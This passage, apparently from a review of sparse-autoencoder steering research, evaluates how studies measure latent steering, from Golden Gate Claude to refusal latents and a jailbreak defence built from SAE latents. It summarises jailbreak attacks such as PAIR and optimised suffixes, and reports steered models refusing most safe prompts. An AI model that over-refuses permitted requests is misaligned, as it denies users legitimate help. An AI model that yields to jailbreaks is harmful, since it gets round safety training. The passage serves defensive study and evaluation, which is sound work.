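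The worst result matters too, but it tends to get worse as the researcher tries more prompts. A low percentile, such as the score that 90% of answers exceed, is easier to compare between studies. Separate success rates for different types of prompt would also help, because an overall rate of 50% could hide a predictable weakness, such as a latent that works on stories but fails on code.

### Keeping the best strength

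Choosing the best of many steering strengths makes a latent look better than it is, because the highest score is partly due to chance. Suppose a latent succeeds on 20% of prompts at every strength, and a researcher tries 14 strengths on five prompts each. If results at different strengths were independent, there would be a 57% chance that at least one strength succeeded on three or more of its five prompts. Real results are correlated between strengths, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. AxBench avoids the problem by scoring the chosen strength on different prompts from those used to choose it.

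In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained "chunk-level" SAEs, which encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of the activation at each token. One version, Mean-Chunk, reconstructs that average. In a sample of 1,000 latents from each dictionary, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's latents represented a meaningful concept rather than a surface pattern, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The paper's steering test did not use held-out prompts.

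To test steering, Wang and colleagues added the decoder directions of 1,000 latents per dictionary to Qwen3.5-9B, apparently on only one prompt for each latent, and generated up to 32 tokens. A judge compared the steered text with the unsteered text and gave two ratings from 0 to 100. C is 50 if the text has not moved towards or away from the concept, and higher if it has moved towards it. H is 100 if steering has not made the text less coherent. The score is

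s = C (0.7 + 0.3 H/100)

An unchanged text therefore scores 50. But a text that is full of the concept and unusable (C = 100, H = 0) scores 70. AxBench would give it 0, because its fluency rating would be 0.

Wang and colleagues tried strengths of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, and up to four higher ones if none of these changed the text, then kept each latent's highest score. Unchanged text scores 50, so a latent that leaves the text unchanged at any strength gets a final score of at least 50, however badly it behaves at the others. For example, a latent might have no effect at a strength of 1, then push the text away from its concept at higher strengths and score 40, 30, 20 and 10. Its final score would be 50, the same as for a latent that does nothing.

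Mean-Chunk had the highest average steering score. However, taking the maximum across strengths favors latents whose effects vary widely between strengths, because it ignores their worse results. This bias affects every dictionary, since all went through the same procedure, but not necessarily by the same amount. Mean-Chunk may well be better for steering, but this test can't establish that its latents are more reliable.

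The test would be better if researchers chose each latent's strength on one set of prompts and reported its success rate on another, with a confidence interval. Some of the new prompts should come from a different source, because two halves of Alpaca-Eval contain similar kinds of requests, and a strength that works on both might still fail in a long conversation or in another language. Researchers should also report results at neighbouring strengths. If a small change in strength makes steering fail, the latent may be hard to use even when its best score is high.

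## Case studies of single behaviours and their side effects

In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. The company had turned up the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought the bridge into most of its replies. In Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, a user asks how to spend $10, and the model suggests driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it writes about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison, in a post also called *Golden Gate Claude*, reports asking for pet pelican names and getting "Golden Gate" as the first suggestion.

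The demonstration showed that one latent can dominate open-ended conversation on subjects nobody chose in advance. However, the announcement gives no success rate and does not report whether the steered model could still answer factual questions or do arithmetic. Anthropic called the edit "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations, but replies about a bridge are not evidence of precision, which would require measuring what else had changed.

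The demonstration also gives little evidence about the latent's ordinary role. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the median text that activates the latent is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own scoring. The label describes the latent's strongest activations, and steering at ten times the maximum is even further from its typical activations.

### An Eiffel Tower latent in Llama

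A later open reproduction used a latent for the Eiffel Tower in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latent's highest recorded activation was 4.77, so ten times that would be about 48, but coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked "Who are you?", the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and repeated itself meaninglessly at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. No single coefficient worked well on both prompts.

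The experimenters tuned the steering strength by trying a range of coefficients on 50 prompts, using AxBench's three ratings for concept, instruction and fluency. The best coefficient was roughly half the length of a typical activation at that layer. They then tested this coefficient on 400 other prompts and compared steering with a system prompt that instructed the unsteered model to mention the tower in every answer.

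The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency, each out of 2. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the system prompt. As in AxBench, no answer can have an overall score between 0 and 1, so at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one rating.

Clamping the latent instead of adding its direction brought the tower into more answers without reducing the other ratings. This result, from a different model and a single concept, is the opposite of what Wu and colleagues found in AxBench. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent.

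Steering with several latents was only slightly better than steering with one. The experimenters found 19 latents that clearly referred to the tower, chose eight from four middle layers, and searched for the best combination of strengths. With two or all eight, the answers became a little more fluent and mentioned the tower a little less. The latents may be redundant, or the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were very noisy.

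Prompting also did well in a small test from January 2025 with broader goals, such as making a model more creative or professional. *Mind the Coherence Gap* describes ten goals, each tested on 30 prompts with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. An automatic tool chose several latents and their strengths for each goal. Steering with these latents reduced coherence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale and changed behaviour less than adding the goal to the prompt. When asked for a story, one model steered towards creativity repeated the word "ideas". Combining prompting and steering changed behaviour the most but still reduced coherence.

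### Anthropic's study of social bias

Five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic tested steering more systematically on the same model. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) covers 29 latents from the 34-million-latent dictionary whose labels relate to subjects such as age, gender, discrimination, politics and neutrality. The researchers tried nine strengths between −20 and 20.

They measured ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. They measured bias with BBQ, which covers nine kinds of social bias, and political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration.

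Accuracy on MMLU held up reasonably well at steering strengths between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. Surprisingly, the range was about the same for all 29 latents. If these strengths use the same scale as those of Templeton and colleagues, clamping the bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation was well outside the range.

Some effects matched the latents' labels. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50% (this and the next two figures are apparently percentage points). But the same latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent for concern about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9%. A researcher relying on labels would have chosen the less effective latent for changing the model's answers on immigration.

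A label can also leave unclear whether strengthening a latent will increase or reduce a behaviour. Strengthening a latent labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's gender bias score by 10%. It also raised the age bias score by 13%, even though the latent does not necessarily respond to text about age. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) shows how steering changed the model's completions of a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, the completions used both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, the model used "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female profession. At 12, it wrote about schoolteachers instead.

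The most promising result was that the latents for neutrality and for multiple perspectives reduced bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a strength of 5, the latent for multiple perspectives reduced the age bias score by 17% without reducing accuracy on BBQ. The neutrality latent slightly reduced accuracy.

Prompts can also have unwanted effects on other topics. Durmus also reports results for prompts that told the model which political views to hold. Changing the prompt from general support for abortion rights to general opposition raised the share of anti-abortion answers from 12.8% to 83% and the share of anti-immigration answers from 16.3% to 51.5%. This side effect on immigration answers was larger than that of the anti-abortion latent. Some of the latent's effect on immigration answers may therefore come from the model's association between these political views, which even a perfectly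 labelled latent could trigger.

The more recent *Shifting Perspectives*, by Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, uses steering vectors to reduce bias. It reports average improvements of 12.8% on BBQ (the dataset used for tuning), 8.3% on a second dataset and only 1% on a third. Anthropic's bias results come mainly from BBQ, so the effects of its neutrality latents could shrink similarly on other tests.

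### A latent that makes a model refuse

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to make Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini safer by strengthening a refusal latent. They used a TopK SAE with 24,576 latents at the model's sixth layer, clamped the latent at every token and kept the error term.

To find the latent, they asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and listed the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each one to 12 and measured refusals on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a dataset of harmful and safe requests that includes disguised ones. The main test used the same dataset, so the selected latent's results may look slightly better than they would on other data.

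The table shows the results for this latent and for the runner-up ("second latent"). GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Condition | Harmful prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Main latent at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
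| Main latent at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Second latent at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both latents at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 26.0% | 8.3% |
| Main latent at 12, only on prompts flagged as harmful | 85.9% | 9.1% | 66.2% | 84.7% |

Steering with the main latent at a strength of 12 made the model refuse almost every harmful prompt, but also two thirds of the safe ones. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 percentage points without steering, 50 at a strength of 10 and 28 at 12. The latent therefore seems to make the model more likely to refuse in general, without making it better at telling harmful requests from safe ones.

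The benefit also varied between topics. In another test, a second model tried to lead Phi-3 Mini towards a harmful answer over as many as ten turns. With steering at a strength of 10, the second model's success rate fell from 80% to 41% for writing malware, but rose from 24% to 28% for blaming the gender pay gap entirely on women's choices. With about 100 conversations per topic, the small rise could be due to chance. Across five topics, steering at a strength of 12 reduced the average success rate from 56% to 33%. Safety instructions reduced it slightly more, to 29%.

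The loss of ability is harder to explain. Guessing on MMLU would give 25%, so a score of 36% means the model had lost most of its measurable knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among its answers, but it chose option C far too often. Its scores also fell in harmless subjects such as mathematics.

### What causes the loss of ability?

When O'Brien and colleagues ran the model with the SAE's reconstruction but no steering, it scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to its normal results, so the reconstruction did not cause the drop in scores under steering.

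Steering with other latents can cause the same kind of loss. A latent for philosophy could reduce benchmark scores even more than the refusal latent did, and it made the model claim that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles.

Increasing the steering strength can sharply reduce a model's GSM8K score while adding few refusals of harmful prompts. Raising the main latent from 10 to 12 halved the GSM8K score but increased these refusals by only five percentage points. The pattern was even clearer in Llama 3.1 8B, where a different latent at a strength of 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 73% with no loss on GSM8K. Raising the strength from 2.5 to 3 increased these refusals by only two more percentage points, while the GSM8K score fell from 61% to 7%.

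Weak steering can also be enough against attacks that add a computer-optimised string of text to make the model more likely to comply. Clamping both Phi-3 latents to 4 reduced the success rate of one such attack from 54% to 13%, while the model's MMLU score fell by three points and its GSM8K score rose slightly. But the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who optimised them against the steered model might do better.

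Two latents with the same effect on refusal can also have very different side effects. Two Llama latents, at strengths of 2.5 and 2, each made the model refuse 76.5% of harmful prompts and about 8% of safe ones. The model scored 39% on GSM8K with the first latent and 77% with the second, almost the same as without steering.

The effect of editing every token is less clear. In the last row of the table, the researchers steered only when a classifier judged the prompt harmful, which avoided almost all of the loss. But they still edited every token when they steered, so the result shows that leaving harmless prompts alone helps, not that editing fewer tokens does. The classifier also came from the team that built Wild Guard, and the researchers used the same one to judge refusals, so it might do less well on other prompts.

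They also tried multiplying the latent's existing value, so that the edit would mainly affect text where the latent was already active, but this still caused damage. Multiplying by 100 had little effect on MMLU or GSM8K. However, on a set of prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, it raised refusals of safe prompts from 22% to 33% without changing refusals of harmful ones. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, far below guessing, which suggests that the model rarely gave a valid answer.

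A direct test would apply the same clamp to only the question tokens, then to only the answer tokens, and compare both with clamping every token. Anthropic lists the lack of this separation as a limitation of its own study, where steering also changed how the model processed the question. Repeating the test with random directions of equal size would help show how much of the damage is specific to the latent and how much any equally large disturbance would cause.

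### Steering in both directions across three settings

Claude 3 Sonnet and Phi-3 Mini date from early 2024, so the strengths and side effects measured on them may not apply to current models. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, August 2026) covers many more latents and studies how Gemma 3 4B represents the speaker when it answers as an assistant, plays a character or writes a story.

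The researchers collected 42,500 samples from these three settings and looked for latents that were active at particular tokens, such as those between the user's turn and the model's. They kept latents that were common enough, distinguished between the settings and, at most of these tokens, did not depend on the exact wording of the prompt.

They then steered with each latent in both directions, adding or subtracting twice its peak activation at every token. They generated three answers to each of four prompts per setting, which gave 12 answers for each combination of setting and direction, or 72 in total. A judge model compared these with unsteered answers and described the main change.

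A latent passed if at least 10 of the 12 answers showed the effect in at least two of the six combinations. Each prompt had only three answers, so the effect had to appear on all four prompts to reach 10. In total, 529 latents from three layers passed.

Weakening latents revealed effects that strengthening alone would have missed. Strengthening any of 92 latents made the text more vivid and literary. Weakening 11 of these made the text plainer and also brought back the assistant's manner. For example, the model commented on how it would play a character instead of playing it.

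Testing several settings was just as useful. One latent made both the assistant and role-played characters repeatedly offer to help, but did not affect characters in stories. Testing only stories would have missed this effect, and testing only role-play would have made the latent look more general than it is.

The rule for passing was not very strict, however. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions in each of the three layers, and 72%, 60% and 40% of these directions passed too. One likely reason is that the judge looked for the most consistent change rather than a change chosen in advance.

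The random directions and the latents differed more in their kinds of effect than in their pass rates. Between 69% and 85% of the random directions that passed had effects that were weak or varied between settings, compared with 21% to 26% of the latents. None of the random directions reproduced the assistant-like effects. The latents had already passed several other filters, so the comparison is not quite equal, but it supports the claims about particular behaviours better than the pass rate does.

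The researchers checked the judge against a person's labels for 191 answers from 25 latents. The judge found 98% of the answers that the person labelled as showing the effect, and 90% of the judge's positive labels matched the person's. This confirms that the judge could recognise an effect, but not that the effect was specific to the latent.

They also repeated the main analysis on Llama 3.1 8B. In both models, they found latents that were active when the model spoke as a character and rarely or never active when it answered single questions as an assistant. Strengthening these latents made the model speak more fully as the character, and weakening them restored the assistant's detached style. In emotional conversations, the activation rose on the first turn in Gemma. In Llama, it started at zero and reached the usual role-play level by the fourth turn, so a single-turn test would have missed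 the change.

The study used one fixed strength in each direction. It gives better evidence than the refusal study about where an effect appears, but it did not measure how the edit affects accuracy on other tasks.

### How typical are these latents?

A case study can establish that a latent has an effect and measure its side effects, but researchers usually choose the latent because it looks promising. Templeton and colleagues state that they selected the bridge latent and the others in the same analysis for being easy to interpret, and that these latents are not representative of the whole dictionary. Anthropic likewise warns against generalising from 29 latents to millions.

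The refusal study is unusually informative because O'Brien and colleagues published results for the candidates they rejected. In their search, the model refused about 58% of harmful prompts without steering. The best latent raised this to 97%, the second best to 84%, and the third to 71%. About three quarters of the candidates left refusals roughly unchanged or reduced them, and the philosophy latent reduced them to 34%. All the candidates had been active during a refusal, so the latent in the main experiment was exceptional even among plausible candidates.

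## Does a more faithful dictionary steer better?

O'Brien and colleagues found one very effective refusal latent among 52 candidates, and a better dictionary might contain more latents like it. Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how faithfully it reconstructs activations, which could help steering in three ways:

- The model would behave more normally with the SAE in place, before anyone edits a latent.
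- Individual decoder directions would be closer to the units the model uses, so steering with them would work better.
- A latent's effect would vary less from one context to the next.

Better reconstruction makes the unedited model behave more normally. But researchers have found little sign that it improves individual steering directions in the dictionaries they have compared. Most of these comparisons average over prompts, so they are little help in judging how consistent a direction's effect is from one prompt to another.

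### What the error term can and cannot fix

An SAE that is faithful in the sense that it barely increases the model's loss will, by definition, leave the model almost unchanged when no edit is made. Imperfect reconstructions can also reduce performance only slightly. Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score fell by only about two points when the model ran on reconstructions. Keeping the error term prevents even this drop, because an edit of size zero then returns the original activation exactly, however poor the SAE is.

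The defence against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, developed shows how little reconstruction can matter. It adds a fixed amount Δᵢ to each of several selected latents, multiplied by a strength α, and keeps the error term. The whole edit therefore reduces to adding one vector:

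x′ = x + α Σ Δᵢdᵢ

Assogba and colleagues compared this shortcut on four models with encoding and decoding every token. The results differed by about two parts in ten million, and the full procedure took 13 to 29 times as long. The researchers no longer needed the SAE once they had chosen the latents and calculated the vector.

Clamping and zero-ablation still need the encoder, but only for the edited latent's activation, so the quality of the whole reconstruction does not matter.

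Keeping the error term cannot fix a poor direction. Suppose the first number in an activation stands for "city" and the second for "capital". Every capital is a city, so the only activations that occur are (1, 0) for ordinary cities and (1, 1) for capitals. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs both perfectly, and so does one with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71). The first uses two latents for a capital and the second uses only one, so a sparsity penalty favours the second, even though its direction for capitals mixes "city" with "capital".

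Adding twice the direction (0.71, 0.71) to an ordinary city gives (2.41, 1.41), so the edit strengthens "city" as much as "capital". The error term is zero throughout, so keeping it makes no difference. This dictionary is sparser and perfectly faithful, but it has no latent that adds "capital" alone.

### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether this happens on a larger scale, using artificial activations built from known features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200 random ones. They trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so both settings matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with any decoder direction was above 0.8.

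In the more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%. So dictionaries with the same reconstruction score can differ about fivefold in how many of the true features they recover.

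They recovered mostly the common features, which account for most of the variance. A dictionary with a good overall score may therefore lack a suitable latent for steering towards a rare concept.

The artificial task may be harder than the real one because it packs many unrelated features into few dimensions. But it was solvable, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common. BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, although it still explained about 67% of the variance.

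The true features of real activations are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with the partly random ones described earlier. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction during training. On Gemma 2 2B, these SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained ones, and scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90. Despite explaining less variance, they did just as well on RAVEL's factual edits.

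The best reply is that these directions were not very random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction perpendicular to r. Training can choose u freely, so d can have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Luo and colleagues found that directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 to a steering vector had 73% of its effect, so 0.6 could easily be enough. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the decoder completely, RAVEL scores were clearly lower, which also suggests that learning the directions matters.

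This reply is a stronger defense of SAE training than of RAVEL. If a mostly random direction scores as well on RAVEL as a fully trained one, the test cannot show which dictionary has the more accurate directions. Steering with one latent at a time, without RAVEL's trained mask, might reveal a difference between the dictionaries.

### Thirteen dictionaries for one defence

Assogba and colleagues directly compared unexplained variance with steering results. To build their defence, they placed harmful requests inside jailbreak templates and encoded the words of each request with and without the template. For each latent i, they calculated Δᵢ, its average activation without the template minus its average with it. They used a statistical test to find latents that changed consistently, then edited the highest-ranked ones.

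The defence worked fairly well. One of the attacks, PAIR, uses a second model to rewrite a request until it succeeds, up to twenty times. On Llama 3.1 8B, the defence raised the safety score against PAIR from 0.17 to 0.67 (out of 1) while lowering knowledge, instruction following and fluency by at most 0.25 each. Under the same limit, a steering vector computed from raw activations reached only 0.18.

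Assogba and colleagues then tried 13 Gemma Scope dictionaries with different levels of sparsity and measured each one's L0 and unexplained variance on their own data. Neither measure was consistently related to the trade-off between safety and the model's other abilities. They conclude that it matters more whether a dictionary contains useful directions for the task, though they still expect an extremely poor reconstruction to do harm.

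This result makes a strong relationship unlikely, but a modest one could easily have gone unnoticed. The researchers plotted the dictionaries in three groups, apparently with only four or five in each, and did not calculate a correlation. All the dictionaries also come from one well-made collection, so the range of quality was limited.

The defence typically edits tens or hundreds of latents, so a fault in one direction may matter less than when steering with a single latent. Some of the selected latents would also have been hard to find by their labels. The 25 highest-ranked in Llama include some with labels about healthy drinks, musicians and Java classes.

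There is also a mathematical reason not to expect perfect reconstruction to help. If the researchers edited every latent, the sum in their formula would be

Σ Δᵢdᵢ = (x̄₀ − x̄₁) − (ē₀ − ē₁)

where x̄ is the average activation over the request's words, ē is the average error term, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mean without and with the jailbreak template. With a perfect dictionary the errors are zero, so the edit is simply the difference between the raw activations. Assogba and colleagues tested this difference on Llama, and safety no longer improved as they increased the strength. The advantage of the SAE therefore came from splitting the activation into parts and leaving most of them out. An SAE can reconstruct the total very accurately and still split it in an unhelpful way.

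### Ninety dictionaries and their interpretability

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, a much larger comparison, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined interpretability instead of reconstruction. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering three models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 9B), five designs (ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated) and six levels of L0 from about 50 to 820.

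For each SAE, they drew 100 latents and measured how well a language model could predict their activations from their labels. They then steered with the same latents and scored the answers with AxBench's three ratings. To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's rank coefficient. For every pair of SAEs, this checks whether the more interpretable one also steers better:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

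This simple version assumes no ties. The result was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the two scores agreed on about 65% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

| Approximate L0 | All latents | After selecting latents by token confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| 520 | −0.22 | −0.18 |
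| 820 | −0.05 | 0.01 |
| All 90 SAEs | 0.30 | 0.08 |

The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries and absent in the densest ones. However, each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 correlation is statistically significant. Each row also mixes three models. If one model is easier to steer and its latents are easier to label, that difference will create a correlation unrelated to the choice of dictionary.

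The overall figure could be too low because the steering scores are noisy enough to make even a strong relationship look weak. They average only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so few answers scored above zero. If 14% of answers score 1 and the rest score 0, an average over 500 answers has a standard error of about 0.016. On Gemma 2 2B, the averages for the five designs differed by only 0.025.

The figure could also be too high, because a clear label helps with both scores. It makes a latent's activations easier to predict and gives the judge a clearer concept to look for. One label, "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", is almost useless for either purpose. Each SAE was tested on its own labels, so a dictionary with simpler labels had an easier steering test.

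In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, an earlier version of the same paper, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) also plotted how well the SAEs preserve the model's loss. Recovered loss was high at every level of sparsity. It rose with L0, while interpretability tended to fall, so more faithful dictionaries were often less interpretable.

These results don't show that more faithful dictionaries steer worse. Two weak relationships don't establish a third, and the recovered-loss figures were all so close to the maximum that they barely distinguish one SAE from another. The researchers already have a loss figure and a steering score for each SAE, so they could calculate the correlation directly. Unexplained variance would be a better measure than recovered loss here because it varies more.

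### Selecting latents by token confidence

Wang and colleagues suspected that latents with no useful effect were hiding a stronger relationship. To find more effective ones, they amplified each latent on a neutral prompt and measured how much the model's confidence in its next token changed. They define token confidence as

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

where the sum covers the k most likely tokens. Despite its name, C is lower when the model is more confident. The researchers used k = 1, so if the top token's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1, C rises by log 5, or about 1.6. They selected latents with large changes in either direction.

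Unlike Arad and colleagues' output score, this measure does not account for which tokens become more likely. A latent that makes the model produce nonsense could therefore rank as highly as one that introduces a clear topic. Even so, the selected latents had higher steering scores on average.

| Latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
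| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score, but this figure is the average gap, in percentage points, between the two methods' gains over unselected latents. Compared directly, the scores in the last row are about 30% higher than those in the row above. The output score did better in 3 of the 15 combinations of model and design, including gated SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, where the results were 0.389 and 0.143.

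Even 30% may be too high. For each SAE, Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents with large changes in confidence and kept the one with the best steering score. Some subsets contained a single latent, whose score came from only five answers. The best of several small subsets will often look good by chance. The comparison with the output score is fair only if the subsets chosen by output score were also picked as the best of several.

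After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is not significantly different from zero. The researchers conclude that interpretability is irrelevant among the latents that steer best. But the interpretability score still came from a random sample of the whole dictionary, while the steering score now came from a few selected latents. A dictionary could have poor labels on average but clear labels for the latents that steer best. To test their conclusion, the researchers would need to compare interpretability and steering for individual latents within the selected group.

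Small subsets also make the steering score noisier, which would weaken any correlation. Comparing only SAEs with similar L0 gives a smaller drop, from an average of 0.17 to 0.10. The relationship could therefore still hold after selection, but more weakly.

### Does sparsity matter?

A less sparse dictionary usually reconstructs activations better, so comparing dictionaries with different L0 is an indirect test of whether faithfulness affects steering. Jørgensen and Hansen ran their main steering tests with very sparse dictionaries, which had an L0 of about 10 or 11. Their steering scores were not greatly different from those of denser dictionaries at the same layers, even though the very sparse dictionaries had presumably lost more of the original activation.

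Jørgensen and Hansen's finding is compatible with the 90-SAE study, although they present the two as a contrast. Wang and colleagues found that interpretability is a better predictor of steering in sparse dictionaries, which does not mean that sparse dictionaries steer better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested only their best latent-label pairs. With about 131,000 latents to choose from, they could have found 50 good ones even if the typical latent was worse.

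RAVEL scores rise with L0, but this may not mean that more faithful dictionaries have better individual directions. SAEBench drops the error term in this test, so a poor reconstruction can damage the facts that should stay the same, and a higher score may only reflect better reconstruction. A denser dictionary also gives the mask more active latents to choose from, which may raise the score by allowing a richer edit.

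### Penalties on activations and on weights

Sparsity may still help limit side effects. In *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026) trained small SAEs on attention queries, the vectors that determine how much weight a token gives to earlier ones. They used these SAEs to steer models towards short, safe or long routes through a grid with walls.

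For each kind of route, they averaged the codes of many examples into a prototype. They then moved a new code in small steps toward the target's prototype and measured "non-target drift", which is how much the code's distance to the other prototypes changed. This drift was up to 4.9 times as large when they trained the SAE with an L2 penalty, which produces less sparse codes, instead of an L1 penalty.

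The figure of 4.9 is the largest of several ratios, and it measures movement within each autoencoder's own code, which could drift without affecting the model's answer. In a separate comparison, Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steered Qwen3 4B towards safe routes with either the sparse code or the raw query vectors. The success rates were similar (15.2% with the sparse code and 14.8% with the raw vectors), but the sparse code led to fewer invalid routes (20.1% against 23.5%). Raw vectors are perfectly faithful because they involve no reconstruction, so the sparse code's small advantage must come from something other than faithfulness.

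Penalizing an SAE's weights serves a different purpose from penalizing its activations. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small L2 penalty on the weights while training TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. They steered with up to 300 latents from each SAE, using three prompts per latent. A judge rated whether the steered text was more closely related to the latent's label than the unsteered text was.

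The success rate rose from 6.3% for the ordinary SAE to 13.0% for the SAE with the penalty, but these figures include only latents with a valid label. All 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had one, compared with 185 of 300 from the other. If the remaining 115 counted as failures, the success rate for the SAE with the penalty would be 8.0%, and the difference from 6.3% could be due to chance.

The penalty also made about 90% of the latents useless, leaving 1,699 of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of the benefit comes from this smaller effective dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents might learn similar ones. They have not yet tested this. A smaller dictionary may be better for someone who picks latents at random, but worse for someone who needs a latent for a particular concept.

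"Stable" in the paper's title refers to training runs, not prompts. With the penalty, about 35% of the remaining latents reappeared when the researchers retrained the SAE from different random starting weights, compared with less than 2% without it. This makes it easier for another team to reproduce a result, but a latent that reappears in every run could still have opposite effects on two prompts.

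The penalty also raised the correlation between interpretability and steering success across individual latents, but only from 0.06 to 0.14. Even with the penalty, a latent's interpretability score is a very weak predictor of whether steering with it will succeed.

### Why SAEs reconstruct steering vectors badly

Researchers have also used SAEs to interpret steering vectors, by passing a vector through the encoder to see which latents it contains. The reconstructed vector often steers much worse than the original. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) found two problems with this procedure in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, so the poor steering may not mean that the dictionary lacks the right directions.

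A steering vector is a difference between activations, but the encoder was trained on whole activations. Activations on almost every prompt share a large component, which the encoder's offsets cancel. Taking the difference removes this component, but the encoder still applies the offsets.

Suppose a latent's encoder weights give −80 on a prompt that shows a behaviour and −84 on one that does not. Adding the latent's offset of 86 gives activations of 6 and 2, a difference of 4. The weights also give 4 for the steering vector, but the encoder adds the offset and outputs 90. If the two prompts were reversed, the correct value would be −4 and the encoder would output 82. Because of the offset, the output is large and positive in either case, so it shows neither the size nor the sign of the difference.

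Mayne and colleagues measured this effect in Gemma 2 2B by encoding a vector of zeros and comparing the result with the encoding of a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The most active latent had a value of 95.04 for the steering vector and 89.06 for the zeros, and the next had values of 36.34 and 35.94. Most of the steering vector's apparent latent activity came from the encoder's own offsets. Making the vector longer does not solve this, because it does not restore the shared component.

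Steering vectors also need negative amounts of some latents, which an SAE cannot represent. Of the latents active on prompts with or without the behaviour, 51.2% were more active on those without it. The steering vector should reduce these latents, but the encoder sets negative values to zero.

The encoder may also activate an unrelated latent that points the other way. One latent was strongly active only on the prompts without the behaviour. Another was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction had a cosine of −0.82 with the first. Moving away from the first latent therefore looked like moving towards the second, so the encoder activated the second. A reader would conclude that the vector adds a concept that hardly appears in the prompts.

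Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the two activations separately and subtracting the codes, which avoids both problems. In the example above, this gives the correct difference of 4, or −4 with the prompts reversed. Assogba and colleagues obtained the changes in their jailbreak defence this way, and their edits steered the model.

A poor reconstruction of a steering vector is therefore weak evidence against the decoder directions. It also shows that low reconstruction error on one kind of vector doesn't guarantee low error on another. An SAE can reconstruct ordinary activations accurately but reconstruct the difference between two of them poorly.

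### Faithfulness and consistency across contexts

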